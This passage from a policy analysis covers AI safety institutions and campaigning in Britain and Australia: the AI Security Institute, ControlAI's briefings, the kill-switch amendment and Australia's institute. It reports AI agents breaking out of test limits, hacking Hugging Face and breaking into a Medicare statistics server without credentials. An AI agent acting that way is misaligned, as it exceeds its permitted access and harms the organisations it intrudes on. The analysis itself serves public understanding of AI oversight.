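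The June export controls on Anthropic's models cut off the institute too, according to Coleman and Lawrence. Britain went without the models for about three weeks. The institute lost access even though, as *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) points out, it had been the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

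In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

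The White House dropped its request after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the Trump administration had softened towards international safety work, but the administration could just as easily change its mind again.

Even with full access, the institute can only advise. It can tell a company that a safeguard is weak or a minister that a model is dangerous, but it cannot delay a release. In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister, Narayan, argued that laws achieve little unless the state has the expertise to enforce them. His example was the factory inspectorate that Britain founded in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. But those inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill without the owner's consent, and the institute's staff have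 no equivalent.

The chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In the same letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she criticised Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI, for taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public research agency, which she called a clear conflict of interest. Three days after the letter, Narayan gave Parliament a long list of cyber security measures, but none would oblige a developer to submit a model for testing.

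The institute relies on ministers for its budget, remit and place in government, and they have changed all three, along with its name, since 2023.

### From safety to security

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. Heijmans and colleagues infer from the timing that ministers wanted to avoid annoying the Trump administration by seeming to judge ethical questions such as free speech. This is plausible, since Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris.

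uktech.news' *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the change removed bias, copyright and freedom of speech from the institute's concerns, and that the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected. By that summer the institute was recruiting specialists in AI-enabled cybercrime. Its director at the end of 2025, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

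The institute continued its research on severe risks. In 2026 its website still listed work on alignment, on controlling systems that do not behave as intended, and on whether AI could escape human control. It also listed the influence of AI on people's views and the resilience of society, neither of which is a security topic in the narrow sense. The institute had dropped very little of its work relevant to loss of control, but the government's best-equipped AI testers were no longer examining problems such as biased systems rejecting job applicants.

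It is harder to tell whether the new name protected the remaining work. The institute kept its funding, grew to more than 100 technical staff and retained enough American trust to test Mythos early. The word "safety" had become a liability in Washington, where the Trump administration dropped it from its own institute's name a few months later. But models were improving so fast that a British government might have funded testing under any name.

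The security label may also have helped safety-minded officials get money for related work. In 2026 the government committed 115 million pounds from its Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. A body known for studying bias would have had more trouble justifying defence money.

But describing frontier models as a security matter also gives the United States a reason to keep them to itself, or at least to inspect them first. The White House made this argument in September 2026, and the new name did nothing to prevent it. On balance, the change seems good for people whose main concern is severe harm, but bad for the civil liberties and equality groups that might otherwise have been their allies.

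### The Burnham government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, broke up the science department and announced an AI Taskforce within days. Its job is very different from that of Hogarth's similarly named taskforce. It is meant to transform public services and promote growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Narayan leads it and now attends cabinet.

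Burnham moved the AI Security Institute into the same office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet. This gave the institute's staff more direct access to the top of government, but they share that access with a larger political project meant mainly to get Britain using more AI.

People from the institute also took jobs close to the prime minister. Ollie Ilott, one of its founding directors, now runs the taskforce. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was already both the institute's chief technology officer and Burnham's AI adviser. This resembles Haas's account of experts carrying their view of a problem into the offices that make decisions. It also makes a few people's careers very important. Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons, and the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security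 Institute* (2026) that she would stay on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the taskforce.

In October the government gave the institute a larger role in setting technical standards. In his speech, Narayan also promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The same day, the institute published guidance on gaps in how developers test models during training (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

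The best candidate for a decision that the institute changed came on 30 November. Burnham told a committee of senior members of Parliament that humans must always keep control of AI, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He read from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors had sent him the day before. The directors believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham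 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Burnham credited the institute in public. In the transcript that one of the committee's members published, Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he says of his intervention that "it has come from the AI Security Institute". Few advisers ever get such a clear acknowledgement. But in the same answer he also credits conversations with AI companies and with other leaders, and there were several further reasons for him to act:

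- He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.
- A parliamentary report published two weeks before the hearing contained many of the same principles, according to Byrne, who helped to write it.
- The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had spoken to him two days before the hearing, and some people in the industry were telling the government that it needed to intervene.
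- A cyberattack had just hit the work and pensions ministry, apparently with the help of AI, and officials had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The timing also suggests that the letter did not start the process. Governments rarely create a cabinet committee and a diplomatic position so quickly, so the directors were probably writing down what they and their colleagues had been telling Burnham for some time. He decided to make the letter public, and may have wanted it partly to support a speech he already planned to give. The institute very likely affected what he said and how urgently he said it, but the published record doesn't show whether he would have set up the committee without its advice.

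The letter also gave a judgement about where AI was heading rather than the results of a particular test. No public document shows that a single test result reversed a government decision. The 115 million pounds from the defence budget is a weaker candidate, because Narayan cited the institute's results alongside incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and did not explain which of them, if any, led to the funding.

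The measures Burnham announced for companies are also voluntary. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also promised the institute's expertise to other countries and asked it to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. That is a lot of extra work for about a hundred technical staff who also have to keep up with each new model. Two weeks earlier, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned against overstretching these staff, although they too proposed new tasks for the institute, including support for British firms that check AI systems.

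### How other countries built theirs

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and France started their institutes after Britain and put them in quite different places.

| Country | Host at the start | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2024 | An information technology agency under the economy ministry | Coordinates the work of many ministries and publishes guides to testing |
| South Korea, 2024 | A state-funded electronics research institute | Does technical research and evaluation with companies and universities |
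| Singapore, 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | University researchers develop testing methods, and government agencies write the guidelines |
| France, 2025 | No new organisation | A network of existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the national measurement laboratory, steered from the prime minister's services and the economy ministry |

An institute's host affects who can join and whom they can reach. A university centre like Singapore's lets academics contribute without becoming officials, but puts them further from the cabinet. This suits Singapore, which Heijmans and colleagues describe as having built its reputation on standards and guidelines and concentrating its limited resources on chosen niches. The French network costs little and is hard to abolish because its members existed before it and have other work. For the same reason, no large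 group in Paris depends on AI safety for their jobs and would fight for its funding. Japan's institute can bring many ministries together, which helps with consistent guidance, but its coordinating role may make it difficult to confront any of them.

South Korea's safety institute has a stronger legal basis than Britain's. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute, so a minister who wanted to abandon the idea would have to contend with the law. Burnham could move the British institute to another part of government without legislation.

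None of the four got the early access to Mythos that Britain did. The design of the British institute probably helped, since few other governments employed so many former industry researchers. But Britain also has decades of close intelligence ties with the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Another middle power could copy Britain's hiring rules and salaries and still find American companies less responsive.

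## Briefing members of parliament one at a time

Officials at the AI Security Institute can warn ministers about a model because they work for the government, but campaigners have to get a meeting first. ControlAI, which wants governments to ban superintelligence, had no contacts in the British parliament when it began writing to members in December 2024. About three policy advisers from the group offered to brief politicians individually on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

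Andrea (2026), a post by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, explains the group's reasoning. The group thinks most politicians have never heard the case that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that no government will accept the burden of preventing this until politicians have heard it. Once enough of them understand the danger, the group expects them to pass national bans and then negotiate international agreements like those against nuclear proliferation.

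People close to the campaign have documented it in unusual detail. In 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted the fullest evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft. They declare this conflict of interest at the start and invite criticism. Most of their figures on the campaign come from ControlAI.

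### From a cold email to an amendment

The campaign works as a funnel, in which each step asks more of fewer people:

1. An adviser contacts a politician without an introduction and asks for a meeting.
2. At the meeting, in person or online, the adviser explains the risk and what could reduce it.
3. The adviser asks the politician to sign a public statement.
4. ControlAI encourages those who sign to speak about the risk in public.
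5. Some of them then use their powers in parliament, for example by securing a debate or tabling an amendment that ControlAI has helped to write.

The four-sentence statement begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It credits specialised AI with boosting growth, innovation and public services, but says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

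This wording is milder than ControlAI's own position. It mentions other people's warnings about extinction, but signatories don't have to share them or call for a ban. They ask only that the government keep a promise from the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy. The boldest part is the claim that superintelligence would compromise security. Politicians could sign for different reasons, and their signatures are weak evidence of how they would vote on a ban.

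### What the numbers show

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to lgonza and the co-author. Ninety-three were members of the Westminster parliament, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 were members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met an adviser later signed the statement.

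Three advisers worked for sixteen months, a total of 48 staff-months. That is about 2.6 signatories per staff-month, or 1.9 counting only Westminster. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees over the period, and counting all of them gives less than one signatory per staff-month, although many worked on other things. Each adviser averaged only three or four meetings a month, which suggests that getting politicians to agree to a meeting was harder than persuading them once they met.

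The conversion rate needs care for the same reason. Politicians who accept an invitation to hear about extinction from AI are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore it, so there is little reason to expect half of the rest to sign. The rate also can't account for all the signatures, because 160 meetings would have produced only about 78 signatories even if each had been with a different politician who did not yet support the campaign. Dozens of others must have signed by email or made up their minds before a meeting began. The authors estimate that more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers brought in only five to ten of them.

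The evaluation also reports that ControlAI reached about 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, but this figure seems to be a mistake. It implies that the 125 signatories came from a group of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords combined, so the calculation appears to include the devolved signatories but not the legislatures they sit in. The 93 Westminster signatories are about 6.6 per cent of those 1,400. With the 279 seats that the three devolved legislatures had before the May 2026 elections added to the total, all 125 signatories make up about 7.4 per cent.

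The correction changes one of the evaluation's comparisons. The authors compare their figure of 8.9 per cent with the 6.8 per cent of local councillors who signed a pledge by the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, but ControlAI's small lead disappears when the Westminster figure is used instead. The corrected numbers also show that ControlAI did better in the devolved legislatures, where about 11 per cent of members signed, than at Westminster. Those legislatures have no power over national security, the subject of the statement's strongest claim.

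### Eight earlier campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures is a lot. They chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting, then collected figures on recruitment, staff and each campaign's starting advantages. They concluded that ControlAI was the fastest or close to it, and had fewer resources than any comparable campaign.

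The table uses their figures. The last column, which they did not calculate, divides sign-ups by the months of work that parliamentary staff put in.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Sign-ups and time | Parliamentary staff | Sign-ups per staff-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 in 16 months | About 3 | 2.6 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 in about 5.5 years | 1–2 | 1.9–3.7 |
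| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 in 12 months | 3–5 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against climate policies | About 50 in 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 0.7–2.8 |
| Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 10–20 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a group of MPs | 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 3–5 | 0.1–0.2 |
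| Results UK | Joined all-party groups | 375 in 40 years | 6–8 | 0.1 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed a pledge, as councillors | 1,152 in 2 months | 1–3 | 190–580 |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | Made a pledge, as voters | 223,737 in 12 months | Unknown | Not comparable |

By this measure ControlAI did well but did not stand out. Zero Hour got about as many sign-ups per month of staff time, though it also had some 75,000 registered supporters putting pressure on their MPs. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI signed up about 46 in sixteen months. The rest of ControlAI's sign-ups were peers and members of devolved legislatures. But the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and a cause that 61 per cent of the public already supported, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of its launch. ControlAI was raising a subject that few politicians had heard of,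 so it is fair to conclude that it recruited quickly for a small group.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that it measures only how fast politicians signed. The paper acknowledges that their support may not lead to legislation, yet it calls ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways of trying to prevent extinction. The data can't support that claim, because signatories haven't promised to vote for anything. Most of the people ControlAI met were backbenchers and peers, who don't decide which bills the government brings forward. Over a similar period, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers, while ControlAI had about one. Elections can also remove supporters from parliament, as in 2024, when the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49.

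### What the Big Ask needed to become law

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is the most useful of the eight for judging how endorsements turn into law, because it succeeded. The campaign began in May 2005 and called for binding national climate legislation, which no country then had. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined its coalition. A total of 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the Commons, signed an early day motion, a type of formal statement that rarely leads to a debate. The government included a climate bill in its legislative programme eighteen months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

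lgonza and the co-author point out that signing the motion was easier than signing ControlAI's statement. The motion was valuable because a government could hardly dismiss a request that nearly two-thirds of MPs had endorsed. ControlAI's 46 or so MPs make up about 7 per cent of the Commons. The Big Ask also asked for one specific law, which the government used its own parliamentary time to pass.

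Ministers might eventually have legislated without the campaign, since most politicians accepted by 2005 that climate change was a problem. The campaign more plausibly affected how soon they acted and whether the targets were binding. ControlAI has to establish that the problem exists and win support for a remedy at the same time, with a much smaller staff. The evaluation presents ControlAI's private briefings as a way round the difficulty of turning public support into commitments from politicians, but the Big Ask reached a majority through public campaigning.

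### Two debates in the Lords

ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords, almost certainly those of 8 and 29 January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the first and warned that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself from superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In the second, a speaker recalled the Warnock committee on human fertilisation, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos before scientists could keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The analogy suits ControlAI's case because it shows that a country can limit a technology before it arrives and influence other countries by doing so.

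The government's position changed little that winter. In a written answer in December 2025, Narayan said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on the evidence. Three days before the second debate, Lord Hunt asked about plans to regulate superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that people still disagreed about what it was and whether anyone could build it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She also pointed to the institute.

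ControlAI may well have caused the debates, since few peers had been talking about superintelligence before it started briefing them. But MPs were already discussing AI safety more generally. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members can't vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Debates like these put a minister's answer on the record, but they don't oblige the government to act.

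### The kill switch

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted it with ControlAI's help. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent sponsored it. The press called the amendment a "kill switch".

The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving a minister power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covered large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure,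 serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it, and failing to comply would have been a crime. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, and the High Court could have cancelled an emergency measure or awarded compensation.

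The amendment was narrower than the publicity suggested. It covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Read literally, this excludes models that a company is still testing, even though the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The text mentions superintelligent AI only in a list of subjects for a regular government report, as one example of systems that could escape human oversight, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claimed that the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence.

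Sobel argued in the Commons on 2 June that most people would be surprised to learn that the government had no "big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). When the bill returned for its final Commons debate two weeks later, Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, asked the minister either to accept the amendment or to explain how the government would get such powers (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). Luke Myer also spoke in favour of last-resort powers over data centres.

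MPs voted on three other proposals that day, and the government won each time by at least 84 votes. Nobody forced a vote on Sobel's amendment, and the bill passed the Commons without it. The amendment's supporters avoided a likely defeat, but nobody learned how many of ControlAI's signatories would have voted against their party. Sobel, Ward and Myer all backed the government in the first two votes, including one on a proposed strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology.

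In July Sobel used a PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, to ask the Lords to take up the idea. In early September peers called for a kill switch as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The government rejected the proposal within about a week, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere or somebody built it abroad (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

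That argument is strong when a model attacks Britain from foreign servers, because the amendment could not have stopped it. It is weaker when the system runs on British machines, which a minister could at least have disconnected. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the related objection that a kill switch would still leave British companies reliant on foreign technology.

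### The government's own amendment

Ministers had not ruled out new powers. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were considering ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations.

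Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same amendment more dramatically, as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If this is right, British officials would no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill to examine a model.

This is the closest the campaign has come to a binding rule, but ControlAI's share of the credit is uncertain. Sobel's amendment had shown that the cyber bill could include provisions on AI, and his supporters kept raising the subject with ministers for months. But the government's version covers investigating incidents, while Sobel's covered shutting systems down. In July, after Sobel's amendment and before the government's version, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. That would have given ministers a reason to want investigative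 powers even if ControlAI had never existed. Drafts from before July could show whether officials were already working on the idea.

### A ban, and the promise Labour did not keep

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill written by ControlAI, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems, which it defines by their capacity to damage national security by getting round or disabling human authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill would also monitor and restrict earlier steps towards such systems, create criminal offences with large fines or prison sentences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

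The rules on earlier steps would probably matter most in practice, because nobody can test whether a system fits the definition until it exists, and by then a ban on developing it would have failed.

Sobel brought it as a private member's bill, which an individual MP proposes without the government's backing. Such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. The government said on the same day that a ban was not the "right approach", though it left room for narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel had expected little else, writing in July that the bill might not bring about an international agreement by itself but would force the government to face the problem.

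Labour's refusal to back a ban is easy to understand, but it is harder to explain why the party never introduced the milder law it had promised. Its 2024 manifesto committed it to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the summer of 2026, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still asking Labour to deliver this. On 4 June, Lord Holmes called in the Lords for an AI regulation bill "now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

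Baroness Lloyd defended a different approach, in which existing regulators oversee the use of AI in their own sectors because they understand them. Ritchie, a Labour supporter who has written on British AI regulation, replies that only developers can prevent some harms, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. He would require companies to test their models before release and to follow safety principles that most have already accepted voluntarily. He cites a December 2025 poll in which 89 per cent of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator.

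The broken promise counts against ControlAI's theory that ignorance is the main obstacle. Labour made the promise months before the campaign began, so someone in the party already understood the case for regulation. By the end of 2025 the responsible minister was saying publicly that people should take superintelligence seriously. The government still did not legislate, despite its manifesto commitment, strong support in polls and a growing list of parliamentarians in favour. Briefing more backbenchers may increase the pressure, but ministers seem to have held back because of other concerns, such as growth and relations with Washington, rather than because nobody had explained the risk to them.

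### Canada and Germany

ControlAI has begun to use the same method elsewhere. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, lgonza and the co-author report. ControlAI says this work led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where Andrea Miotti and a colleague then testified. Other witnesses included the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the researcher David Krueger.

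That is a remarkable amount of access for one employee, and it fits Cairney's suggestion that a few capable people can achieve more in smaller political systems. But Yoshua Bengio had already raised the subject with a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2024, before ControlAI's campaign there began. Most of the witnesses Andrea names lead organisations that share ControlAI's fears, so members probably learned more from the hearings about how strongly those groups feel than about how much experts disagree. ControlAI has also started a Canadian campaign for a ban on superintelligence, but the government's AI strategy placed no duties even on the developers of today's frontier models.

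The group also has one employee in Germany. By March 2026 the two employees had briefed more than 100 lawmakers across Canada and Germany, up from about 50 two months earlier. The German work has so far led to meetings but no hearing or amendment like those in Canada and Britain.

### Overstating the risk and spending credibility

Critics can object that ControlAI and its allies present a disputed forecast as settled. Sobel wrote in July that if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "nobody will control it once it exists". The directors of the AI Security Institute, by contrast, stressed their uncertainty in their November letter to the prime minister.

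Campaigners can fairly reply that the extinction warnings in their statement come from prominent scientists and the companies themselves. The incidents of 2026 also made loss of control easier to imagine. But an agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a company is still far from one that could wipe out humanity, and a politician who has heard only ControlAI's briefing may not appreciate the difference. In his post, Miotti notes with satisfaction that lawmakers often arrive knowing nothing about the risk and leave as supporters. Lawmakers who change their minds that quickly could change them back after meeting with an AI company.

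Another worry is that campaigning for a ban makes officials less willing to listen to anyone who talks about severe risks from AI. Leicht's argument that frontier regulation by middle powers is counterproductive is consistent with this worry. There is little evidence of this effect in Britain so far, because the government rejected the ban and the kill switch but then proposed powers of its own. The demand for a ban may even have made those powers look moderate. The timing doesn't settle whether it did, because ministers were already considering restrictions four days before Sobel introduced his bill, but he had announced the bill by then.

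A broad coalition can also lose control of its message. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that success would mean official recognition of the threat and guardrails against it. She also wanted "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". Ministers could meet that last request by giving British developers more money and computing power, while leaving the most capable models as unregulated as before.

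## Submissions, open letters and incidents: how Australia changed course

ControlAI needed months of emails to get its meetings with British politicians. Writing to a government is much cheaper, because ministries regularly ask for written advice and anyone can send it. Safety advocates in Australia used this route heavily in 2025. Over two years the Australian government proposed binding rules for AI, dropped them, founded a safety institute and then, after an AI agent broke into a health data website, promised a regulator that could fine developers. (Sums are in Australian dollars.)

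### Four documents and their readers

The advocates first appealed to a commitment the government had already made. In May 2024, Australia signed the Seoul Declaration at an international summit on AI. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on large-scale risks, later told the Treasury that the declaration "commits us to create or expand AI safety institutes". The text is looser, since signatories supported efforts to create such institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies. A government could have funded a university project and claimed to have met its commitment. But most other signatories soon had an institute, and Australian ministers had to explain why Australia did not.

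Every year the Treasury invites outsiders to suggest what the next budget should fund. Its officials read these submissions, but they cannot create a programme themselves. A minister has to take the idea to cabinet with a cost estimate and compete with colleagues for the money. A budget submission can therefore realistically ask for a small, costed institution or programme, but it is poorly suited to asking for a law.

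Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) suited these readers well. In January 2025 the group asked for 8 to 50 million dollars a year for an Australian AI safety institute, and compared this with the 45 to 600 billion dollars a year that AI might be worth to the country by 2030. Most of its arguments were economic, including that Australia could sell its expertise in checking AI systems and that distrust was slowing adoption. The group mentioned catastrophic risk only in its fourth argument, on why the government needed its own technical staff. It also cited a recommendation of the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. This gave officials who remembered Robodebt a reason to support the institute that did not depend on their views about loss of control.

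The March 2025 budget did not fund an institute. That month Australians for AI Safety, a campaign linked to Good Ancestors, published an open letter in which experts asked whoever won the coming election to create an institute and pass an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for developers. Officials do not have to answer an open letter. It usually reaches a minister when a journalist asks about it, or when an adviser prepares a reply in case someone does. Because every signatory has to agree to the text, it can include one or two broad demands but no detailed design. Unlike a submission from a single charity, it shows that people with relevant expertise want the same thing.

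The campaign then compared the parties on the same two demands in a scorecard for the May 2025 election. Advocates use scorecards to seek a public yes or no from each party. This works best on small parties and independents, who benefit from a distinctive position and often hold Senate votes that an Australian government needs. A party that expects to win has good reason to stay vague. Even a clear yes is easy to give before an election and may not be honoured, as Labour's unkept manifesto promise in Britain shows, but advocates can quote it afterwards.

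Advocates kept writing submissions after Labor won the election. When the Department of Home Affairs asked in August 2025 for views on the next stage of its cyber security strategy, Good Ancestors argued that the lack of an institute was limiting Australia's understanding of AI-enabled attacks. Its submission included a report on criminal misuse of Claude that Anthropic had published the day before the deadline.

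A consultation response like this goes to officials who are already writing a policy, so it is more likely than an open letter to change the policy's wording. But it has to stick to what the consultation asks, and the officials control only their own department's policies. Home Affairs could at most add its support for an institute in the industry department, because it could not set one up there itself.

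### An institute instead of guardrails

The government had considered binding rules before any of these documents appeared. In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, published a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. They would have applied to AI in high-risk settings and to highly capable general-purpose models. Two months later, a Senate committee recommended a dedicated AI law. The experts who signed the March letter were therefore asking the government to finish work it had already begun.

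The most important opponent was the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy. In August 2025 it recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had worked out where existing laws fell short. The commissioners estimated that AI could add more than 116 billion dollars to the economy over a decade. They thought consumer, privacy and other laws already covered many of the likely harms. Rules specific to AI should be a last resort, they argued, because such rules could duplicate existing laws and discourage companies from using AI. Business groups made similar arguments. Husic, a backbencher since losing his post after the election, continued to call for a single AI law.

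The government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. A week later it published a National AI Plan, which included $29.9 million for the institute but left out the guardrails. If the money covers four years, as is usual in Australian budgets, it is about $7.5 million a year, just below the bottom of the range Good Ancestors had suggested. Advocates who suggest a wide range should probably expect funding near the bottom of it.

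Ministers confirmed the new approach in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). "Established laws" would remain the foundation for handling AI risks, and the institute would help the government keep those laws under review.

The institute may have made it easier for the government to drop the guardrails. Ministers could point to it when people asked what they were doing about safety, and it was far cheaper and far easier politically than a new law. No published document shows that ministers reasoned this way, and the Productivity Commission's advice might have been enough without the institute. But any campaign that asks for both a testing body and a law risks a government setting up the testing body and treating the matter as closed.

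The advocates probably deserve some credit for the institute. Like Canada, Australia could have copied the idea from its allies without prompting from a charity. But if the government had only wanted to keep up with them, it could have acted soon after Seoul, and it waited eighteen months. The advocates spent much of that time giving it a cost estimate, reasons to set up an institute and regular reminders. Their documents may have influenced the timing, or the government may have needed something to announce after deciding against the guardrails.

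### An agent in a Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament, describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. The agent then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

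OpenAI later told the government that the agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

The news took 83 days to reach the government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email.

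By then Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had been to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders about working together on advanced models, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026). OpenAI had reported the breach through a public inbox despite its access to the government.

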